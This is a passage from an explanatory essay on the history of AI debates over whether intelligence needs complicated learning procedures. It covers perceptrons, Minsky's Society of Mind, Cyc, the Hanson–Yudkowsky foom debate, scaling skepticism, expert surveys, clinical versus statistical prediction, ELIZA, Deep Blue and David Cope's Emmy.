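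Minsky and Papert's main theorems also covered the layer of fixed detectors in Rosenblatt's machine. Each detector looked at some of the points in a picture and passed its result to the threshold unit. A detector that looks at both inputs makes exclusive-or easy, so Minsky and Papert asked how many points the detectors have to look at for other tasks. To tell whether an odd number of points is on, which extends exclusive-or to many inputs, at least one detector must look at all the points. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points a detector must look at grows without limit as pictures get larger.

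These results do not apply to networks with several layers of adjustable units. An "or" unit fires if at least one input is on, and an "and" unit fires if both are. An output unit that subtracts "and" from "or", with a threshold of 0.5, computes exclusive-or. In the 1960s researchers could wire up such a network by hand, but they had no good procedure for training it. A threshold unit is either on or off, so slightly changing a weight in an early layer usually doesn't change the output, and this gives the learning procedure no information about whether the change helped.

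Minsky and Papert had no theorem about multilayer networks. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. They also wrote that learning at a useful speed requires a good deal of structure beforehand. If that structure counts as part of the learning procedure, this is a form of claim (a), that the procedure must be complicated.

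David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that the judgment was wrong, at least for small problems. They replaced the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change to any weight slightly changes the output, and used backpropagation to compute the gradients. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988 that small demonstrations showed little about how the method would work on large problems. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, since nobody had yet tried the method at anything like today's scale.

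### How the controversy closed and reopened

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the usual story, in which *Perceptrons* proved that neural networks were a dead end and researchers gave them up, came from the rise of symbolic AI. This approach represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules. Its researchers needed to establish it as the legitimate approach, and they gained authority over the field and its funding. Specialists could interpret the book's mathematical results in different ways, and someone who wanted to work on multilayer networks could take them as a reason to do so.

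According to Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), as the dispute ended, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved towards adaptive filters for signals, where a single layer was useful, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI and built the robot Shakey. Rosenblatt continued to defend perceptrons, but died in a boating accident in 1971. Olazaran called the training of multilayer networks the field's "reverse salient", the lagging part that holds back the rest.

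When neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history of the field. Olazaran took this as further evidence that the theorems had never forced anyone to abandon the whole approach. His explanation fits the book, whose verdict on multilayer networks was only a conjecture. But the researchers who left also had a technical reason, since they had tried and failed to train such networks.

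Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two daughter sciences of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One was modelled on the brain and the other on computer programs, and in the tale Papert played a part in what happened between them. He admitted that some hostility lay behind *Perceptrons*. He also had a broader complaint about both programmers and people who built neural networks. He wanted artificial intelligence to explain how falling in love differs from playing chess, as well as what the two have in common, and he thought the field resisted this.

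### Minsky's society of agents

Minsky and Papert began working on a theory of those differences in the early 1970s. Minsky published it in 1986 as *The Society of Mind*, a book of 270 essays of about a page each. He described a mind as made up of simple processes, which he called agents. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and Get switches on others that move the arm and grasp the block. Builder only switches on other agents, and none of the agents can build a tower by itself.

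He used the same idea to explain an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one. Most five-year-olds say the tall jar has more water, while most seven-year-olds say the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the younger child has agents that compare heights and widths, and the height agent usually wins. The older child has gained a manager for judgments of appearance. When "taller" suggests more and "thinner" suggests less, they cancel out, and the decision passes to an agent that remembers that nobody added any water. The older child's agents are better organized, though each may work as it did before.

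Minsky's remark that there is no trick comes near the end of the book, where he added that intelligence gets its power from diversity, not from a single perfect principle. Most of the book argues for claim (b), that the finished mind must be complicated. But Minsky also described several kinds of learning, such as merging examples into one description, collecting examples that won't merge, and changing the form of a description, so he expected the learning procedure to have many parts too.

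Minsky's explanation of the water experiment is plausible, but he devised it after the results were known, and a different set of agents might explain them equally well. He never built a program that tested the whole theory.

### Cyc and the case for entering knowledge by hand

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat first tried to write a program that would make discoveries by itself. His program AM, finished in 1976, started with about a hundred concepts from elementary mathematics and some 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found the natural numbers and the primes, and then ran out of things to discover. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that AM had benefited from a lucky match between mathematics and the programming language Lisp. AM represented concepts as very short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics.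 In other subjects, most changes would produce nonsense.

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, drew a general conclusion in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first published in 1987. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programs that match human experts, for example in diagnosing infections, do so mainly because of the specific knowledge that people have put into them.
2. These programs fail badly outside their specialty. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on general knowledge or an analogy with something else, so a program needs very broad knowledge too.
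3. A program learns most easily what is close to what it already knows, so one that knows almost nothing learns very slowly.
4. People should therefore enter common sense by hand, until the program knows enough to learn the rest by reading.

Lenat and his colleagues denied that there were any "Maxwell's equations of thought", a reference to the four short equations that sum up electricity and magnetism. In their third step, they argued that a learning program, even if it were short, would make little progress without a huge store of knowledge to start from. This is an argument for claim (a) if complexity is measured by built-in knowledge.

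Lenat had already begun building the store in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". Its staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, and a program drew conclusions from them. In one of Lenat's examples, a user asks for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc finds one with the caption "A man helping his daughter take her first step". The caption doesn't mention a smile, so Cyc has to combine the rules that parents love their children, that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone, that a first step is a milestone, and that happy people smile.

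Common sense turned out to be full of contradictions. There are no vampires, for instance, but Dracula is a vampire. The staff divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, so that a statement could be true in a novel but false in the real world. General logical reasoning was also too slow with that many rules, so they wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take 350 person-years, and he hoped that by the mid-1990s it would learn mainly by reading, but it never did. Yuxi Liu, who wrote a critical history of the project in 2025, estimated that it had produced about 30 million assertions and taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp, which took over the project in the 1990s, sold reasoning software to businesses and government agencies. Lenat died in 2023. In his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist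 Gary Marcus, he proposed combining Cyc's explicit reasoning with language models.

Cyc is strong evidence that entering common sense by hand is a poor route to general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without that knowledge. Language models learned a great deal of it, including the kind of facts Cyc's staff had typed in, from text that people had written. Lenat and Feigenbaum were probably right that an intelligent system has to know a lot, but wrong that it would need so much of that knowledge before it could learn well.

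### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project might suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it might. How plausible this is depends partly on how many separate ideas and tools an AI system needs. A single team might find the last of a few general insights, but no team is likely to build thousands of tools and gather a great deal of specialized knowledge alone. A later book collects the debate, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

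Yudkowsky relied heavily on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have the same general plan, but only humans build rockets. He inferred that a modest improvement in design can make a huge difference to ability. Yudkowsky later recalled that Hanson called this a one-time gain from humans becoming able to accumulate knowledge through culture. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many companies making specialized parts and adding to a shared pool.

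Hanson also made a forecast, based on asking a dozen or so AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent, and most had not noticed any acceleration. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The sample was very small, and the calculation depends on steady progress, which a single powerful general method would disrupt.

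In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took it as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and ended up with a stronger and simpler program, without needing parts from a large market of specialized suppliers. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate its own practice. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

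Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He said programmers still solved most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty was usually managing the complexity. He had claimed only that simple tools would not be enough, not that all of them had been found. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems with broad abilities, and the human brain was the only one available.

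Both men argued from very few cases. Hanson's standard also doesn't specify what counts as the system. GPT-3, released three years later, is very complicated if he meant the trained model and fairly simple if he meant the learning procedure. The same ambiguity applies to the human brain, because an adult brain is the product of both genes and learning.

One reader who found Hanson more convincing said they would change their mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asked for a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, to see whether AI programs really differed from other software in being more general or in improving by a few big jumps. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay after GPT-3 came out and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A plain, off-the-shelf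 design with a lot of computation had beaten many specialized algorithms, this time on language tasks.

### Why most laboratories held back from scaling

Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from new insights, but OpenAI made GPT-3 largely by enlarging a model it already had. In 2020, Gwern tried to explain why other labs had not done this first. He wrote as an advocate, ending his review of the past decade with "shame and humiliation to the critics", and he chose which testimony to quote.

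He distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, researchers who have an architecture that scales only need to enlarge it. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still find the right algorithms, roughly by copying the mammalian brain one module at a time, but can then scale up each module. He thought Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was too practical and short-term to make such an expensive bet.

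Gwern gave three more general reasons. Researchers thought large models cost too much. Many had spent years on elaborate methods and did not want to admit that these methods were a dead end. Nobody could prove in advance that scaling would work. OpenAI, which had less money than its rivals, scaled up anyway because its leaders believed it would work. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that the ideas already existed and the missing pieces were data, computation and "conviction".

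Cost was certainly an obstacle for universities. Gwern quoted Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, on Hinton's visit to Berkeley in the early 1980s. Afterward, Norvig and his fellow students wrote their own neural network program. It learned exclusive-or and then something slightly harder. They ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, but it never settled on an answer, so they returned to knowledge-based systems. Gwern estimated that a 2020 graphics processor could do all that computing in less than a thousandth of a second. The students fairly judged that this simple learning procedure didn't work, because they couldn't see how much more computation it needed.

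DeepMind could have afforded to train a model like GPT-3. By Gwern's own figures, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as DeepMind had already used for AlphaGo Zero. The cost would matter to DeepMind mainly if people doubted the model would work, since a few million dollars is a lot to spend on an experiment they expect to fail.

There is better evidence that proof was lacking. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, recalled people saying that existing reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by trial and error with rewards, had no chance at the video game Dota 2. Some people inside OpenAI thought the approach might be a dead end. Zaremba was surprised when existing methods worked extremely well at sufficient scale, though he added that the project had also involved a fair amount of game-specific work. Gwern had dismissed the scaling hypothesis as close to numerology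 when he came across it in 2004. As late as 2020, he had expected the gains to be tailing off by the time models reached about 100 billion weights. He said he knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of GPT-3's abilities.

Later events also fit this explanation better than they fit a lack of courage. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Gwern had expected rival laboratories to be too set in their ways to catch up with OpenAI until it was too late, but DeepMind seems to have changed course quickly once it had evidence.

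Prestige is the hardest of Gwern's explanations to test, because he mostly inferred people's motives from how they reacted online. For a 2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether larger versions of existing techniques, using the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in their field. Only 17 per cent agreed, but respondents guessed that 47 per cent would. If they had rejected scaling to fit in, they would presumably have thought that most of their colleagues rejected it too, yet they greatly overestimated its popularity. This counts against simple conformity, though some may still have been protecting their own work.

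### Technical reasons for doubt

Other researchers gave reasons unrelated to money or status. In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Constantin (2017) believed that if human-level AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not merely from scaling up and tweaking existing deep learning. She listed neural networks and backpropagation as major past advances, and designs such as the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over an image, as minor ones.

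Four months later a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. On Constantin's scale it would probably count as a minor advance. If so, progress since then has gone further without a major breakthrough than she expected. But her examples of major breakthroughs are short procedures. A perceptron's learning rule takes a few lines, and backpropagation is not much longer. She doubted that researchers had all the ideas they needed, but the missing ideas could still be simple.

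Gary Marcus's doubts were closer to Minsky's view. *AI needs a training reboot*, O'Reilly's summary of a talk by Marcus, reports that he argued speech recognition, object recognition and Go were all one kind of problem. "Intelligence is many kinds of problems", he said, and common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning might need other methods. This supports claim (a) only if one learning procedure can't handle several kinds of problem. At the time, he could point out that no system did. Language models have since used the same training procedure for translation, programming and conversation, which weakens the argument considerably, even if they do some of these things unreliably.

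François Chollet, an AI researcher who wrote a widely used deep learning library, also thinks that scaling up today's deep learning can't produce general intelligence, as BBVA OpenMind has reported. The chapter *Future of AI* in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, gives some of his evidence. It describes how language models gave the standard answer to altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, whether or not that answer still made sense. Developers patched the failures that people reported, but small changes to the wording could bring them back. According to the chapter, more than 25,000 people are employed full time to review such failures and write better answers.

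If Chollet is right about the patching, a model may solve a particular puzzle because people worked on that puzzle, which would make its success weak evidence about the learning procedure. His examples can't settle how far scaling will go, because the next generation of models may solve the same problems without any patching. To distinguish patching from improvement due to scaling, researchers need to test models on problems that developers have not seen.

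Arguments of this kind are common enough that AI Impacts catalogued them in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. The group left out arguments that only attack the case for optimism, and took no position on which of the rest were strong. Gwern's account is therefore at best incomplete, since many people doubted existing methods because they thought they could see specific things those methods didn't do.

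### What the surveys asked

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, as deep learning was taking off. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Only 170 people replied. Just under half of them chose cognitive science, about four in ten chose artificial neural networks, and a little over a third chose faster hardware, with a similar share for large datasets. No approach won a majority, and the ingredients of the scaling hypothesis ranked below cognitive science.

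AAAI (2025), a presidential panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, combines chapters organized by 24 experienced researchers with a survey of 475 people. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in yielding artificial general intelligence, 76 per cent called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. Some 53 per cent were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

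The 76 per cent can't safely be generalised to all AI researchers, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. The panel warned of self-selection bias in the answers on embodied systems. If the share who answered the questions on general intelligence was in that range, the 76 per cent represents about 110 to 200 people. Company researchers, who have the most direct experience of training very large models, were also a small minority of the sample.

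Journalists tended to narrow the survey's question, which was about "current AI approaches". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as being about neural networks alone. The survey's phrase was vague, because respondents had to decide whether it covered the newer models that work through a problem in many steps before answering. The Decoder does list weaknesses that the panel saw in existing systems, including long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular events, which suggests that the researchers had specific gaps in mind.

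In a separate question, AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of the respondents, 61.8 per cent said half or more, including a quarter of all respondents who said three quarters or more. The other 38.2 per cent said a quarter or less. The meaning of "half" is unclear, since it could refer to the code, the computation or the importance of the parts. Symbolic techniques can also be very simple. For example, a program that searches through every possible proof in order of length takes very little code.

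The 2022 survey of language researchers came closer to asking about built-in knowledge. About half of the respondents thought some important problems would require representations based on linguistic theory, and about half thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Many more respondents rejected the idea that scaling was sufficient than supported either of these additions, so a fair number of them must have thought something else was needed.

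Some prominent researchers doubt scaling because they want a better simple procedure. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run. In a 2025 interview he called language models a dead end, objecting that they imitate what people write and do not learn continually from the results of their own actions. The programmer John Carmack, who founded a company to develop general intelligence, thought in 2022 that a few important ideas were still missing, but he expected the finished program to be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write.

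## How people reacted when simple procedures performed well

People have written down their reactions after a simple procedure did well at something they thought needed expert judgment, understanding or feeling. The oldest dispute over such a result predates artificial intelligence and concerns formulas short enough to work out by hand.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. To predict who would succeed, he took 21 facts about each person, such as type of crime, age and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

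In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' overall judgments of the evidence with predictions from a fixed rule, which used all or part of the same evidence. After a correction to one study, the rule did at least as well as the experts in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of these studies, in which college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades. The rule used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the rule did, and men's grades less well.

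By 1996 there were 136 usable studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a rule, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl called a difference decisive if it was about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The eight had nothing obvious in common. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which put the rules' average advantage at about 10 per cent. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the rule, which if anything gave them an advantage. But nearly half the studies were ties, so the results don't show that the experts were incompetent.

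The rules did not even need carefully chosen weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared two applicants for graduate school. One had 750 on the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, and a college grade average of 3.3. The other had 680 and 3.7. Test scores and grades use different scales, so the formula first turns each figure into a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25. With equal weights, the totals are:

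- first applicant: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53
- second applicant: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

The second applicant wins. If the test counts double, the first applicant wins by 1.87 to 1.60, so the weights can change the result in a close case. They matter much less over a whole pool of applicants. If X and Y are standardized and uncorrelated, X + Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 3/√(2 × 5), or about 0.95. Even X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which reverse the weights, have a correlation of 0.80.

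At the University of Oregon, Dawes gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave the students. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of only 0.19 with those ratings, though that figure was based on just 23 of the 111 students. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried 10,000 sets of random weights, requiring only that each measure count in the right direction. The average correlation for those formulas was 0.39.

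Dawes also described a formula for marital happiness that subtracts the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026) still called such models "almost laughably simple" in *The surprising power of simple predictions*.

Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. So the formulas are simple partly because experts have already supplied the knowledge built into them. Their success suggests that experts overestimate how complicated their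 way of combining evidence needs to be. But each formula is made for a single question, so its success is little evidence of how complicated a general intelligence must be.

### What the clinicians objected to

University administrators disliked the formulas too. When Dawes proposed a points system for dividing up fellowship cuts, his committee told him "you can't systemize human judgment", then adopted such a system six months later. A dean dismissed the difference between correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 by saying "Twice nothing is nothing". A hospital stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although no known clinician had done better.

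Grove and Meehl collected 17 objections to using formulas and thought most of them were confused or applied a double standard. Clinicians complained, for example, that a formula's probabilities are only estimates, which is also true of a clinician's. Others said that statistics cannot apply to a unique person. In response, Grove and Meehl asked readers to imagine a doctor who recommends an operation but won't say how often it succeeds because the patient is unique. They also rejected the charge that formulas are cold and dehumanizing, since a doctor can choose the treatment with the best record and still be kind.

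A few objections have merit. A formula from one clinic may fit another clinic's patients less well, though staff can check this by counting its successes and failures. It is also hard to decide which group's statistics to apply to a person. The estimate of a 75-year-old man's chance of dying within a year may depend on whether it is based on all men his age, those with a damaged heart valve, or those with a damaged valve who also walk five miles a day. All three estimates can be correct, and statistics alone doesn't determine which to use. An expert who relies on past cases has the same problem.

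Meehl himself raised the best objection to relying on formulas. If a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and someone then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Clinicians argued that they often notice such facts. Grove and Meehl replied that if clinicians were usually right when they overruled a formula, they would do better than the formula overall, and they don't.

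That reply is hasty, as Grove and Meehl partly conceded a few paragraphs later, because clinicians also disagree with formulas when they weigh the same facts inconsistently. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 20 of them, the clinician has noticed something special, and she is right in 15. In the other 80, she disagrees only because she has been inconsistent, and she is right in 30. She is right 45 times and the formula 55, so the formula is more accurate overall even though her deliberate exceptions were worth making. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

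Clinicians have compared better with formulas in later medical research. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of predictions about how patients' illnesses would develop. Median discrimination, the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, was 0.73 for formulas and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 31 favoured the formulas, 35 favoured the clinicians and 58 showed no significant difference. Formulas did better in the four studies that compared calibration, which is whether, for example, about 30 per cent of patients given a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. This evidence is weak because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, but it counts against the idea that formulas nearly always outperform clinicians by a clear margin.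 For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences mostly to where doctors and rules set the threshold for calling a result positive.

Grove and Meehl blamed clinicians' resistance mainly on poor scientific training. They also suggested fear of job loss, professional pride, attachment to theories, and a "diffuse resentment" of computers that compete with human minds. These explanations are plausible, but Grove and Meehl didn't measure any of them. Some clinicians may have been thinking of cases like the broken leg, where they know an important fact that the formula leaves out.

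### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. In Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, the example that best shows the method is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program looks for keywords and finds "you", which leads it to this rule:

(0 YOU 0 ME) → (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

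Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the left side splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The 3 on the right stands for the third piece, so the program replaces it with "hate" and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". It would handle "It seems that you admire me" in the same way, because the rule doesn't depend on what either verb means.

Other rules made the program look more attentive than it was. Some keywords outranked others, so for "I know everybody laughed at me" it could ignore "I" and ask who in particular the user was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had said earlier. In the published conversation, for example, a woman types only "Bullies", and the program seems insightful when it asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. Weizenbaum reported that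 the largest dictionary anyone had tried contained about 50 keywords.

Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules partly to dispel the impression that the program was intelligent. Once someone explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". In his account, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Turing had complained of the same reaction in 1950, but Weizenbaum thought it was the right one for ELIZA.

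Many users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program, credited it with more understanding than it had. This tendency to overestimate simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

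People also want privacy when they write in a diary, so the secretary's request doesn't prove that she believed ELIZA understood her. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later said that her father had missed the human need behind the story. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that many users avoided remarks that would make ELIZA produce nonsense, which suggests they knew its limits and were helping to keep up the illusion. Weizenbaum explained that casting ELIZA as a therapist also helped the illusion. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and ELIZA's users likewise read intelligence into its replies.

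### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue played chess by search. It followed possible moves, replies and further replies, scored the positions at the end, and assumed that each side would choose what was best for itself. Suppose it has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between positions worth 3 and −2 points to Deep Blue. After the second, the choices are worth 1 and 0. The opponent would pick −2 after the first move and 0 after the second, so Deep Blue plays the second, even though the first could lead to the best position.

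The 1997 version of Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Its search principle was simple, but it also had a good deal of built-in knowledge. Its custom chips scored about 8,000 features of a position, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, first played the chess computer Deep Blue in February 1996. In the opening game, it pushed forward a pawn that he could easily capture. He wrote in *Time* that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He later learned that Deep Blue's calculations had run far enough ahead to include winning the pawn back. He decided that it had not made a sacrifice, and asked whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for completely different reasons from a person's. He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997, after suspecting that a human had helped the machine.

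Kasparov's team also took an odd move near the end of the first game of the rematch as a sign of very deep calculation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told the writer Nate Silver years later that a bug had made the program choose the move at random. If so, the team's reaction fits Braitenberg's warning that people overestimate the complexity of a mechanism when they see only its behaviour. In 2017 Kasparov compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

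The roboticist Hans Moravec took Kasparov's first impressions more seriously. In a 1998 essay on computer hardware and the brain, he argued that Deep Blue's builders didn't play chess well enough to appreciate what Kasparov had noticed. He predicted that the engineers who know advanced robots best will be the last to admit that the robots have real minds, because from the inside they will see only machinery, just as a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope.

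Moravec is right that familiar parts don't rule out a mind. But Weizenbaum was also an engineer who knew how ELIZA worked, and he was right to have a low opinion of it. An engineer's reluctance to see a mind in a machine therefore isn't evidence that one is there. Kasparov couldn't have settled whether Deep Blue had a mind either, because he saw only its chess, and it could do nothing else.

### The AI effect and its best defence

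The AI effect is people's tendency to stop calling a task "intelligent" once a program can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring pattern in the field, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people call it just a computation. Santoro and Monin use the same name for a related result from their laboratory experiments.

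There is a good defence of the AI effect, which many people treat as plain goalpost-moving. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), predicting that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or even play draughts. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He added that this took nothing away from Kasparov, because a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

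Probability makes the defence more exact. Let G mean that a machine has general intelligence and W that it plays chess at champion level. Seeing W multiplies the odds of G by

P(W | G) / P(W | not G)

Someone might think that 90 per cent of generally intelligent machines would play chess that well, but only one in a thousand of the others. A win would then multiply her odds that the machine is generally intelligent by 900. Once she learns that fast search is enough, she should greatly raise her estimate for machines without general intelligence. If she raises it to 90 per cent for machines built to play chess, a win by one of them no longer changes her odds, and she has good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

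This objection works only if the machine lacks the wider abilities that the test was meant to reveal. It doesn't justify a critic who stops calling a machine intelligent merely because she can follow its steps. The objection is also harder to make when one system does many different tasks, because the critic then needs to find a separate shortcut for each task or an explanation that covers them all. If she names a new test only after each success, no success can prove her wrong.

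We can't tell from these stories how common the AI effect is, because writers repeat striking reactions and nobody counted the spectators who still called Deep Blue intelligent or had never thought chess needed much intelligence. The machine's success, the explanation of its method and the publicity also came together, so it is hard to tell which changed people's minds. The ELIZA effect is the opposite tendency, to credit a program with more understanding than it has, and the same person can show both. Kasparov credited Deep Blue with a new kind of intelligence before he knew how it had chosen its move, and with very little once he knew.

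### David Cope's music and Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter also wrote in 1979 that a program able to compose music like Chopin's or Bach's would have to make its own way through the world and feel joy and sorrow. In 1981, while stuck on an opera, the composer David Cope began work on a very different program, which he called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or Emmy.

To write a chorale in Bach's style, Emmy cut Bach's chorales into single beats and recorded which notes each voice moved to next. It then chose another beat, often from a different chorale, that began on those notes, and repeated the process, so each join was one Bach had used. Music made only in this way would wander, so Cope added rules for phrases and larger structure, and kept short patterns that appeared in several of a composer's works. He also chose what went into the program and which results to publish.

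In 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon: one by Bach, one by Emmy, and one that the music professor Steve Larson had written in Bach's style. The audience took Emmy's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's, and Larson told the *New York Times* that he was upset. The test was very small. Three pieces can be matched with their composers in six ways, two of which get every piece wrong, so blind guessing would get all three wrong a third of the time. The result suggests that listeners couldn't reliably tell the pieces apart, but it can't show that they preferred Emmy's.

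Emmy disturbed Hofstadter more than Deep Blue did. He played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on the piano and found it worryingly good. In Cope's book *Virtual Music* (2001) he listed his fears that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. This is nearly the reverse of the AI effect, because Hofstadter accepted that the music was good and lowered his opinion of the human achievement. But Emmy worked from Chopin's own music, so much of what moved him may have come from Chopin. In that case the mazurka shows that rearranging a composer's work can preserve its feeling, which gives less reason to think Chopin was shallow.

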